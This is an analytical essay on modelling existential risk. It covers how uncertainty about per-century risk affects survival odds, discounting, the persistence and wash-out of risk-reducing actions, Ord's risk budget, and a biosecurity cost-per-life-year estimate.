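If the per-century risk r is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over the possible values of r. For more than one century, this average is higher than the chance of survival at the average r.

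Short-term forecasts raise the same problem. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war compounds to 63% over a hundred years if the rate is certain. A forecaster who thinks 0.2% and 1.8% a year are equally likely also gives 1% for next year, but should give only 51% for the hundred years. After fifty years of peace, this forecaster should favour the lower rate.

### Uncertainty is different from variation

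Uncertainty raises the chance of survival only if it concerns something that lasts. The table shows four ways to arrange risks of 1% and 39% so that the average is 20%:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% or always 39%, with even odds | 46% | 18% |
| Always 20% | 11% | one in 5 billion |
| 1% or 39%, drawn afresh each century | 11% | one in 5 billion |
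| 1% and 39% in alternate centuries | 8% | one in 90 billion |

If chance sets each century's risk independently, surviving one century is no evidence about the next, and the result is the same as for a steady 20%. Risks that alternate between 1% and 39% are worse than a steady 20%, because 0.99 × 0.61, or 60.4%, of the worlds survive each pair of centuries instead of 64%. The earlier sequence of 20%, 10% and 5% shows a smaller version of this effect. Its average risk is 11.7%, but it gives the same chance of survival as a constant 11.9%.

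For a given average risk, we should be more optimistic about long-term survival if we are unsure how dangerous the world is, and less optimistic if we know the risk varies from century to century.

Some doubts about a risk clearly last from one century to the next. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a suspected danger may not exist, and quotes Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial'". If the danger isn't real, it is absent from every century, so it would be a mistake to treat the doubt as a separate chance in each one.

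### Weitzman's lowest possible rate

The same mathematics came up in a dispute among economists about interest rates. Economists often discount future benefits. At a constant interest rate r, a dollar paid in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, and this number is called the discount factor. The right rate for the far future is unknown, and Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that we should average the possible discount factors, not the possible rates.

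For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. A dollar paid in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today at the lower rate and almost nothing at the higher one, so the average is 6.8 cents. At the average rate of 3%, it would be worth only a quarter of a cent.

Weitzman then works out the single rate that would have the same effect at each date. If scenario j has probability pⱼ, rate rⱼ and discount factor aⱼ(t), the effective rate at time t is:

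R(t) = Σ pⱼ aⱼ(t) rⱼ / Σ pⱼ aⱼ(t)

The effective rate, R(t), starts at the ordinary average of the possible rates. Compounding then shrinks the weight of high-rate scenarios faster than the others, until the scenario with the lowest rate has nearly all the weight. R(t) falls towards that lowest rate, however unlikely it seemed at the start.

To apply this to survival, we can replace the interest rate with the risk of extinction and the discount factor with the chance of surviving to time t. R(t) is then the average risk among the worlds that still exist at time t. The argument is stronger here than in economics, because Weitzman has to assume that an investment is worth its average present value, whereas the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each possible rate.

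Weitzman adds that if rates stay low for a very long time but eventually return to a normal level, the result holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia. Similarly, a world that is safe for a thousand centuries and then returns to ordinary danger is unlikely to last ten million centuries.

Stern's and Ng's estimates of extinction risk show how quickly the lower rate comes to dominate. Stern's 0.1% a year gives a plausible 90% chance of surviving a century, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that it also implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, which seems much too high. The next table sets Ng's rate at exactly a tenth of Stern's.

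| Years | Survival at Stern's rate | Survival at Ng's rate | Survival with even odds on each | Survival at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 60.7% | 30.7% | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |

Over one century, averaging the rates gives nearly the same result as averaging the survival chances. Over 10,000 years, someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about half what Ng's rate gives. That is about 45 times the chance given by the average of the two rates. But uncertainty can't bring the effective rate below the lowest rate in the range. Even at 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point.

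### What if the risk could be anything?

Suppose now that we know nothing about r except that it is constant, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. None of the participants in the debate over Bostrom's calculation works through this case, but the algebra is short. The chance of surviving n centuries is:

∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1)

This century's risk is one half, and if humanity survives it, the next century's risk is one third, then one quarter, and so on. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same rule to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The chance of surviving ten million centuries is one in 10,000,001, or about 10⁻⁷. If the risk per century, r, were known to be 50%, that chance would be about 10 to the power −3,010,300.

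Thorstad's restatement required a survival chance of at least 10⁻⁸. If the risk is constant and known, it must be below one in 543,000 per century to meet that requirement. But someone with the uniform prior expects a 50% risk this century and still has a survival chance ten times the required minimum. Thorstad's calculation is correct for a known rate, but it doesn't show that someone who is unsure of the rate must expect a low risk now.

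The 10⁻⁷ chance of lasting the full billion years comes almost entirely from the small part of the prior where r is close to zero. Among the worlds that last that long, 95% have a risk below one in 3.3 million per century. If r couldn't be lower than 0.01%, the chance would be at most about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

The answer depends heavily on how we represent our ignorance. If we treat every order of magnitude of risk as equally likely, from one in a billion up to certainty, this century's risk averages 4.8%, and the chance of surviving a billion years is about 19%. That chance is about two million times as high as it would be if we treated every percentage point as equally likely, though both priors could be considered neutral.

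### Is it overconfident to give survival less than 1%?

Beckstead puts the probability of surviving for a billion years at 1% or more because so much about the future is unknown, including how people will prepare for these risks. In the passage Sittler quotes, Beckstead also rejects figures above 99% and admits that any specific number would be arbitrary.

Evidence on human judgement gives some support to this caution. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) describes a study that asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. The right answer was outside the range about 46% of the time. If people are wrong that often about facts they could look up, they should hesitate to be 99.9999% sure about the next billion years.

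Sittler answers that such survival is a conjunction of ten million claims. I could therefore think it very unlikely without having strong opinions about any one century. But the number of claims alone doesn't determine the probability of their conjunction. With the uniform prior, the probability of surviving the first century is one half, while the probability of surviving the last, given survival until then, is 0.9999999. Each century survived makes survival of the next more likely, so the probability of surviving all ten million is 10⁻⁷, which is low but far higher than the probability of getting heads on ten million independent coin tosses.

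That figure is still 100,000 times lower than Beckstead's minimum, so general ignorance alone doesn't justify 1%. A person can reach 1% by giving a 2% credence (degree of belief) to a long-run risk of one in 14 million per century, which gives even odds of surviving a billion years. The disagreement is over whether a 2% credence in so low a risk is reasonable. Sittler similarly says that whether 1% sounds cautious or daring doesn't settle the question, and that people need to state what they think causes extinction risk.

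### Which reductions gain from uncertainty?

Uncertainty about a constant per-century risk r can make the future look far more valuable without increasing the value of reducing this century's risk. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v whatever the value of r, so averaging over the possible values of r also gives f × v.

Suppose a project removes a tenth of this century's risk in each of the 1,000 worlds. Among the 500 safer worlds, it saves half a world on average, and a saved world lasts an average of 100 centuries, so the gain is 50 centuries. Among the 500 dangerous worlds, it saves 19.5, but each lasts an average of only about 2.6 centuries, so the gain is again 50. The total gain is 100 centuries, or a tenth of a century per world, the same as at a known risk of 20%. But the expected future is about 50 centuries, compared with 4 at the known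 risk.

Uncertainty about later risk does raise the value of absolute cuts. Subtracting d from this century's risk is worth d × v/r, and the average of 1/r is much higher than 1 divided by the average r. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.051v, ten times its value when r is known to be 20%.

With the uniform prior, the average of 1/r is infinite, which seems to make every absolute cut infinitely valuable. But a project can't remove more risk than there is. If it removes d, or the whole risk where that is smaller than d, its value is:

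d × v × (1 + ln(1/d))

If a century contains a billion lives, this comes to about 194 lives for Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk, compared with 20 at a known risk of 50%. That is almost ten times as many, but still far below Bostrom's hundred million.

Uncertainty about later risk makes a relative cut more valuable only if we have some credence that later risk will be lower than today's. The cut is worth the probability-weighted average of f × r₁ × v/r, where r now refers only to later centuries. Suppose that this century's risk is 20%, with a 90% chance that it will stay there and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% immediately after this century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 20v, or 200 times its value if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance of a fall.

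Even if risk isn't expected to rise or fall, the cut is worth more when today's risk is a poor guide to later risk. Suppose that this century's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, and that the permanent risk afterwards is too, independently of this century's risk. The cut is then worth about 1v instead of 0.1v, because it can save a world that faces a 39% risk this century but only 1% afterwards.

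### Tarsney's minimum credences

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) gives the most detailed treatment of unknown long-run risk. Longtermism is roughly the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney tests it by comparing $1 million spent on public health in poor countries with $1 million spent on reducing existential risk. The health spending buys 10,000 years of healthy life.

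For the second grant, Tarsney assumes that humanity would raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it spent all its labour during that time on survival. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the grant raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this estimate much too pessimistic, since early efforts should achieve more than average ones, but deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

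After the first thousand years, the grant's benefit can disappear in two ways. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation the grant saved, or a new civilisation may arise in the world where, without the grant, humanity died out, so that the grant no longer makes a difference. Tarsney combines both kinds of event in one annual rate, which is the most important number in the model and the hardest to estimate.

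If humanity stays on Earth, the safety grant beats the health grant only if this rate is below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 830,000 per century. Tarsney calls that threshold "extremely demanding". If humanity starts to settle the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. Tarsney thinks a rate below that is plausible but far from obvious.

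These thresholds assume that the rate is known, and uncertainty changes the result. Tarsney argues that we should assign a probability of at least one in 1,000 to space settlement and, given settlement, at least one in 1,000 to a rate no higher than one in a million a year. At those minimums, the probability of both is only one in a million, but that is enough to make the safety grant at least 47 times as valuable as the health grant. Tarsney also considers a one in 100 chance that settlement spreads at 80% of the speed of light or faster, and a one in a million chance that future people use the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. With all four assumptions, the safety grant is at least 160 billion times as valuable.

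Tarsney notes that an unknown constant rate behaves like a falling one, as it does in the 1,000 worlds. This raises the grant's value because the grant adds a fixed 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the chance of surviving the first thousand years, and the unknown rate applies only afterwards. The model therefore allows a dangerous present followed by a very safe distant future, which can make a safer century worth so much. Space settlement adds to the effect, because a longer-lived civilisation also reaches many more stars. Over some ranges, a tenfold fall in the rate makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable.

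Tarsney admits that the minimum credences are judgements. One reviewer suggested that the probabilities of the fast ships and the simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks probabilities that low would be overconfident, because both technologies seem feasible and future people would have understandable reasons to want them.

### The December 2025 reply

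Bentham's Bulldog uses similar reasoning against Thorstad, with simpler numbers. There might be only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring existential risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that a world saved from one catastrophe would avoid all the others until then. Averting a catastrophe would then be 100 times less valuable than if a safe future were guaranteed. But if Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁴⁸, and dividing that by 100 hardly matters.

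Multiplying the two 10% figures gives a 1% chance, q, of surviving later risks. Even with Bostrom's lower estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth a million lives in expectation.

Bentham's Bulldog also points out that arguments like Thorstad's cancel the value of enormous futures only if the probability of those futures falls at least as fast as their value rises. Anyone with some doubt about a model in which this happens should give some weight to models in which it doesn't. The uniform prior shows how strict this condition is, because the expected length of the future has no limit even though the chance of lasting at least n centuries is only about 1/n. The expected length grows very slowly, however, reaching only 15.7 centuries over Bostrom's billion years and gaining about 2.3 more each time the horizon becomes ten times longer.

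*Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, names this style of argument. It quotes Bentham's Bulldog alongside another writer, who says that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the 1%, which is itself a substantial claim about ten million centuries. One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post argued that in ordinary life, larger offered rewards tend to have lower expected payoffs, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be different.

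### Relying on unlikely futures

Averaging over unknown risk also has the drawback of making the value of safety work depend on outcomes that will probably never happen. With the uniform prior, only about one world in 1,000 survives 1,000 centuries, yet nearly three fifths of the 15.7 expected centuries come after that point.

Ord generally defends these calculations, but in comments on Thorstad's paper he wrote that uncertainty about the final level of risk tends to raise the expected length of the future. He gave the example of a one in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long as the nautilus, which adds 1.25 million years to the expected future even if humanity dies out tomorrow in the other 399 cases. Ord thought a better criticism might accept the estimates as correct averages but question whether we should choose by averages when so much of the value comes from the extreme tail.

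The worry is fanaticism, the willingness to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide what we do. In a later paper on climate change, Weitzman found that an "infinitesimal" chance of a near-zero discount rate could make the expected harm very large. Sittler concludes that if we give enough credence to models with astronomically large futures, we should focus only on those futures, which many people would resist.

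Tarsney suggests measuring how much the safety grant's advantage depends on extreme outcomes by ignoring the best and worst ones, up to some small combined probability, until the health grant wins. On a pessimistic view, the advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A more optimistic person, who thinks the safety grant cuts risk by one in ten million and that space settlement and very low long-run risk are each more likely than not, might have to ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before the health grant wins. Both could agree that the safety grant has the higher expected value, but the pessimist has much more reason to distrust that comparison.

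### Can the expected value be undefined?

*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the average may not exist. The problem arises if we assume that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its lives, and that we should compare actions only by expected value.

Under the uniform prior, if there is no final date, the expected length of the future is infinite, although every possible future ends after a finite time. If each future has a 60% chance of being good throughout and a 40% chance of being equally bad throughout, the good futures contribute an infinite positive amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount. The sum has no definite value, even though good futures are more likely than bad ones.

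Wilkinson's own model is based on the expansion of the universe, which will eventually move distant settlements apart so fast that nothing that happens in one can affect another. Each settlement may die out or found new ones. If settlements found new ones at least as fast as they die out, extremely large futures are likely enough to make the average infinite or undefined. To the objection that a disaster might destroy every settlement at once, Wilkinson replies that we should give some probability to the laws of physics ruling that out. Any probability above zero is enough, because mixing an undefined gamble with an ordinary one leaves the whole undefined.

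If that is right, we can't use expected value theory to show that reducing extinction risk is good, or even that two identical breakfasts are equally good. Wilkinson calls this absurd and considers two kinds of fix. One gives extra value, good or bad, less weight as outcomes become more extreme. This makes the average finite but gives up neutrality towards risk. The other, which Wilkinson prefers, removes equally probable slices from the top and bottom of the range of outcomes, compares what is left, and checks what happens as the slices shrink towards zero.

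With the second repair, the value of preventing extinction depends on whether the future is more likely to be good or bad. If the two are equally likely, a higher chance of reaching the distant future is worth nothing. If good futures are even slightly more likely, any increase in that chance is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today.

Wilkinson's extinction example involves an absolute cut, since it adds a fixed amount to the chance of reaching the distant future. A relative cut in the Simple Model behaves differently. With the uniform prior and only good futures, the future has infinite expected value with or without the project. But a relative cut f raises the chance of surviving n centuries by f/(n(n + 1)). Summed over all n, these gains equal exactly f centuries, so the project is still worth f × v.

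Bostrom's calculation avoids the problem by assuming a fixed population and stopping after a billion years, which keeps every average finite. Someone who accepts Wilkinson's argument can't rely on those limits unless they are certain of them, because even a small credence in settlements that keep multiplying would make the average undefined again.

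## Which risks can people acting today predictably change?

The value of reducing a risk matters only if someone can reduce it. Thorstad's second objection to the cumulative measure was that people today have little control over risk in distant centuries.

The objection applies to some actions more than others. A stockpile of vaccines that expires after fifty years lowers only this century's risk. A treaty that restricts work on dangerous viruses may also lower later risk, if later governments keep to it. A self-sufficient settlement in space might bring a safe period closer or make one possible. In the formula S = (1 − r₁) × q, the stockpile changes r₁, the treaty may change both r₁ and q, and the settlement changes q.

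The next table compares these effects for a world that faces a 20% risk in each of five dangerous centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. The expected value of its future is about 330v.

| Effect of the action | Gain |
|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of this century's risk | 8.3v |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in all five dangerous centuries | 43v |
| Removes a tenth of the 0.1% risk in every safe century | 36v |
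| Ends the dangerous period one century early | 82v |
| Adds one percentage point to the chance that the danger ends after five centuries, where otherwise it never would | 3.3v |

People alive today could achieve the first gain alone. The second and third depend on what others do over hundreds or thousands of years. Ending the danger a century early is worth ten times as much as the first gain, so a project with a one in ten chance of doing so would be about equally good. Judging whether any real project has that chance is much harder than judging whether a vaccine works.

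### How much does persistence add?

Thorstad grants that new international institutions might reduce risk for several centuries. But in the Simple Model, where risk never falls on its own, removing all risk for k centuries is worth only k centuries. Four hundred years of perfect safety are worth 4v, whether the usual risk is 20% per century or 0.1%.

A relative cut f in every future century changes the risk from r to (1 − f)r. The value of the future was v/r − v, so the gain is:

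(f/(1 − f)) × v/r

If risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth 0.56v, and permanently cutting it by 90% is worth 45v. *High risk, low reward* uses these figures to argue that even permanently reducing risk may not have astronomical value if risk is high. The 90% cut still leaves a risk of 2% per century, which makes the chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years about 10^−87,739.

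Thorstad gives the value of a relative cut that lasts one century and of one that lasts forever. The cases in between follow from them. A world that is still there when a temporary cut ends loses the rest of the permanent cut, which would have been worth as much from that point on as it was at the start. The gain from a cut that lasts k centuries is therefore the permanent gain multiplied by the chance that catastrophe strikes within those k centuries:

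[1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)^k] × (f/(1 − f)) × v/r

For a 10% cut, this gives:

| How long the cut lasts | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 0.96v | 1v |
| 100 centuries | 0.56v | 6.6v | 10v |
| Forever | 0.56v | 11v | 1,111v |

Making a reduction in existential risk last longer adds the most value when the world is already fairly safe. If the risk is 20% per century, a reduction that lasts ten centuries has 86% of the value of a permanent one, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit from the rest. The same ten-century reduction has less than a thousandth of the value of a permanent one if the risk is 0.01% per century.

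Sittler shows that permanent cuts to risk also bring increasing returns. At 20% risk per century, permanently removing the first tenth of the risk is worth 0.56v, while going from an 80% cut to a 90% cut is worth 25v. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%. Thorstad knows of no proposed action that would eliminate risk for all time.

### How long do effects last?

Muñoz Morán treats persistence as a variable, measured in years. An action immediately reduces the risk by some fraction, and after a set time the risk returns to its earlier path. If the risk would have been 50%, 50%, 20% and 40% in four successive periods, an action that halves it for the first three leaves 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%. Muñoz Morán's examples include a law on computing power for AI that a new government will probably repeal after five years, and a shield in space that protects Earth from asteroids for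 thousands of years.

In one worked example, existential risk is 20% this century and 0.01% a year afterwards, and an action halves the risk for five years. If the world in this example can last at most 10,000 years, the action is worth 28.6 years of life at today's level.

Muñoz Morán also calculates the value of a much smaller action, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, for five levels of persistence. Here are the results, converted from fractions of a year, for a world where each year has the same value:

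| Persistence | Constant risk | Dangerous period, then low risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 16 hours |
| 5 years | 4.4 hours | 3.2 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

(The report's text says that persistence can raise the value by up to 30 times, but under constant risk its own table shows a rise of about 440 times between one year and 2,000.)

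Muñoz Morán concludes that an extra year of persistence is much more valuable for an action that lasts one year than for one that lasts a hundred. At a constant risk of 20% per century, however, the difference is modest. The 101st year adds about 80% as much as the first, since humanity has an 80% chance of surviving that long. The value of each extra year falls much faster when a dangerous period ends, because little risk is left to remove. Increasing persistence from 50 years to 500 therefore multiplies the value by more than six in the first column but by less than two and a half in the second.

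In this analysis, assumptions about growth matter far more than how long an action's effect lasts. In the world with a dangerous period, extending the effect from 5 years to 2,000 makes the action 35 times as valuable. If the value of a year grows with the cube of time instead of staying constant, the action with a five-year effect becomes about six million times as valuable.

Muñoz Morán suggests that the real effects of actions to reduce existential risk are unlikely to last more than 50 years. Some actions might reduce risk a lot for a short time, or a little for a long time, but few would reduce it a lot for a long time. Politics and technology change, and somebody else would probably take a similar step eventually. This is a hypothesis, and Muñoz Morán's report offers no record of past interventions to support it.

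The last of these reasons can greatly shorten an action's effect. If one government founds an institution that lasts 500 years, but another would have founded much the same institution twenty years later, the first government has made a difference for only twenty years.

Ord, whom Sittler quotes, expects something like this on a larger scale. If reducing extinction risk is clearly worthwhile, later generations may see that and do it systematically, whatever people do now. This would raise q, and therefore the value of surviving the present century. But it would lower the value of trying to reduce later risk today, since later generations would do much of that work anyway.

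### Will later generations keep the risk down?

Effects that fade can still keep risk low if each generation renews them. Thorstad calls this a problem of coordination between generations and gives four reasons it is hard. Risk must be kept so low that achieving this may require large sacrifices, if it is possible at all. Each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm from extinction, so it would have to care unusually strongly about people born later. Most people are impatient and only moderately altruistic. And a generation has little power to monitor or punish its successors, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others.

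The second reason gets stronger as the world gets safer. In the Simple Model, the present generation's share of the benefit of averting a catastrophe equals r, the risk per century, so it falls from a fifth when the risk is 20% to a millionth when the risk is one in a million. People who inherit a very safe world therefore have the weakest selfish reason to keep it safe, although doing so might also take few resources by then.

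Thorstad would need 100,000 risk-free centuries to offset one century at 10% risk, but that is only 1% of the ten million in question. If those centuries carried no risk instead of one in a million, the chance of surviving all ten million would rise by 10.5%, which almost exactly offsets the 10% lost in this century. The offset comes from more worlds surviving the later centuries, since the worlds that end in this one are still lost.

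Repeated lapses in coordination are a much bigger threat than a single one. Six centuries at 10% risk, whenever they occurred in the billion years, would nearly halve humanity's chance of surviving to the end. If one century in every thousand were that dangerous, humanity would face 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving them all would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Thorstad is right that coordination would be hard, mainly because it would have to hold almost without interruption.

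### Ord's risk budget

Ord told Thorstad that keeping risk down is a necessary part of existential security. *What is existential security*, a forum post that is mostly quotations from *The Precipice*, gives Ord's definition of the term as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To get there, humanity must escape the immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards that keep the total risk within Ord's finite budget.

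In his example, humanity first brings the risk down to 1% per century. If the risk stays there, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average. If the risk keeps falling by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the risks for all centuries add up to 10%, and humanity has a 90.46% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

The chance of surviving for good depends heavily on the starting level of risk. If risk began at Ord's one in six and fell by a tenth every century, that chance would be only about 17%. The risk would have to fall by about a quarter every century to give humanity the even odds that Ord estimates.

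The forum post adds that a constant risk can also fit within a budget if the future has an end date. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord thinks a steady decline may be easier to achieve than it looks, because some work reduces risk in many centuries. Sittler quotes his examples: methods of arms control developed for nuclear weapons might work for other dangers, general research on existential risk should help with all of them, and stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arise. With enough work of this kind, the same effort each century could keep lowering the risk.

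But this requires effects that never fade. Suppose each century's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk and lasts for five centuries. Starting from 1% per century, the risk falls to 0.59% and stays there, because each new contribution only replaces an expired one. Humanity would last about 169 centuries on average instead of 100, and catastrophe would still be certain eventually. To follow Ord's path, later generations would have to maintain all the old safeguards as well as add new ones.

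Ord's proposed constitution for humanity is meant to commit future generations to keeping existential risk low. Thorstad asks what means of binding people who had no say in the agreement would be ethical. A binding institution could also do lasting harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that cuts the risk of extinction from terrorism this century from 1% to zero but makes the future permanently 5% less valuable, because it is more authoritarian and less diverse. If the best future is worth 1, the expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The world government would still appear to be the better choice in a model that counts only extinction.

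### Do effects wash out?

Many people think the effects of almost any action eventually disappear. Extinction seems to be the exception, since it can't be undone. A vaccine stockpile that prevents extinction this century has a permanent effect even if the stockpile is gone in fifty years.

Fading is easy to add to the Simple Model. Let w be the chance that an action's effect on risk ends in any given century. If w and r are both small, a relative cut f is worth about:

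f × v / ((1 − f)r + w)

Fading therefore limits the value of a lasting effect much as background risk does. In a world with a risk of 0.01% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 1,111v. If the effect has a 1% chance of ending each century, the cut is worth only about 10v, and if the chance is 10%, about 1v. Lowering the background risk further would hardly raise the last two figures, because the effect would end long before the world did.

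As with unknown later risk, a small chance that an effect is permanent can dominate the average. If the effect has a 10% chance of ending each century, but there is a 1% chance that it will never end, the cut is worth about 12v instead of 1v. The cut's value therefore depends heavily on whether permanent effects are a real possibility.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that several developments with lasting effects could begin this century. In the past, rulers died, their successors had other values, and no institution reliably carried out its founders' wishes. Advanced AI could remove these limits. For example, a dominant government could build an AI system whose goal is to enforce a constitution, and put it in charge of the police and the army. The government could store copies in several places and compare later versions with the original to check that their goals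 had not changed.

Much longer lifespans could also keep the same people in power, and settlers might hold star systems that no one else could capture. According to Forethought, leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then another forty, so they don't need a permanent hold on power at the start.

Human societies have always been in flux, which is an obvious reason to doubt that they will lock in permanently. Forethought compares this history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows why the future need not resemble the past, but it doesn't show that lock-in will happen soon. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges permanent lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but this is an opinion about events with no precedent.

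Forethought's argument about lock-in is mainly about values, laws and the distribution of power. A permanent government might still be careless about extinction, so lock-in would produce a lasting reduction in r only if the institution that endures aims to reduce risk and is good at it.

Forethought also questions whether extinction is as permanent as the models assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation while Earth was still habitable. If none did, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. These probabilities are guesses, but if they are roughly right and these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems.

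### Can anyone predict the direction?

An effect can last without being predictable. The problem of cluelessness is that we can rarely tell how our actions will affect the distant future. In Thorstad's example, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government or the founder's main opponent, and the government itself might have turned out to be bad.

Work on existential risk seems to avoid this problem, because people can identify present dangers and act against them. If the future is likely to be good, preventing extinction now is probably good too, whatever happens later. Thorstad replies that the models used to value such work may still be badly wrong. Researchers had neglected at least three important factors (period risk, background risk and population change), so there are probably others nobody has found.

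This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't favour low ones, because a neglected factor could raise the value of an action as easily as lower it. Thorstad allows for this. He presents cluelessness as an alternative to concluding that the work is less valuable than people thought, and he leaves readers to decide how uncertain to be.

Cluelessness is a more serious problem for attempts to influence distant centuries. Suppose the institution in the example, whose effect has a 1% chance of being permanent, also has a 1% chance of backfiring and permanently raising risk by a tenth. The expected gain then drops from 12v to about 3v. The vaccine stockpile is less exposed to such reversals because it has to work only once, in the near future.

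Forethought suggests that the founders of the United States may have shaped the very long-term future. Their values have lasted for about 250 years, and could last much longer if the country leads in advanced AI and builds those values into permanent institutions. But the founders could not have foreseen AI. If they do shape the next million years, that will show that effects can persist, but it will be little evidence that people can predict them that far ahead.

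### What would count as evidence?

Forethought sets three conditions for an effect that matters in the very long run: it could easily not have happened, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future. The same conditions apply to an effect on risk.

To check whether an effect persists, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. If other countries soon adopt the same safeguard by themselves, the original one made little lasting difference. We can't observe the risk of extinction directly, so we use indicators such as the number of nuclear warheads or the time it takes to detect a new disease. An effect persists if the indicator stays better than it would have been, even after the safeguard's founders have died, its first funding has run out and hostile governments have come and gone.

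The best evidence of predictability would be a record of forecasts. People who start an institution could write down which risks they expect it to reduce, by how much and for how long, and others could check the results decades later.

We can test persistence over centuries, but hardly over millions of years. If 29 similar institutions had each lasted a hundred years, we could be 95% confident that their chance of failing was below 10% per century. The sample would have to include every institution of that kind, since a list of famous survivors would prove very little. The United States Constitution alone is weak evidence, because about half of such institutions would last 250 years even if they had a 24% chance of failing each century.

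To show in the same way that the chance of failure is below one in a million per century, we would need about three million centuries of experience without a failure, such as a thousand institutions lasting 3,000 centuries each. No historical record can provide that, so the case for such long persistence has to rest on how the effect maintains itself. For an AI system that enforces a treaty, engineers would have to show that its goals would stay the same through millions of rounds of copying and repair, and that nobody who wanted to change them could get control of the system.

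## How much does the measure change a real cost estimate?

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of human extinction from disease. Its lowest figure is about 12 cents. Thorstad recalculated the same case with other dangers included and got $250, about 2,000 times as much.

The programme in question would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank thought this would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the price of a century of such protection at about $250 billion. They assume that it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because a disease that could kill everyone would probably be designed to defeat medical treatment. Their formula is:

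cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of extinction-level outbreaks in a century, R is the 1% relative cut, and L is the number of life-years lost in an extinction. They assume ten billion people would live for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and round L down to 10¹⁶, which is equivalent to a million years at that population.

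If N is 2%, the programme removes 0.02 percentage points of risk. Multiplying 0.0002 by 10¹⁶ gives two trillion life-years, at 12.5 cents each.

### Three guesses at the biological risk

There is no record of extinctions from which to estimate N, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three methods and called the results rough, order-of-magnitude guesses.

One method uses the survey from the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction before 2100 and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.

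Another estimate starts from laboratory accidents. A report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance that risky pathogen research in the United States would accidentally start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to include other countries. They then assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would cause extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

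The remaining method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and assume that a tenth of those lead to extinction. They make a similar calculation for war.

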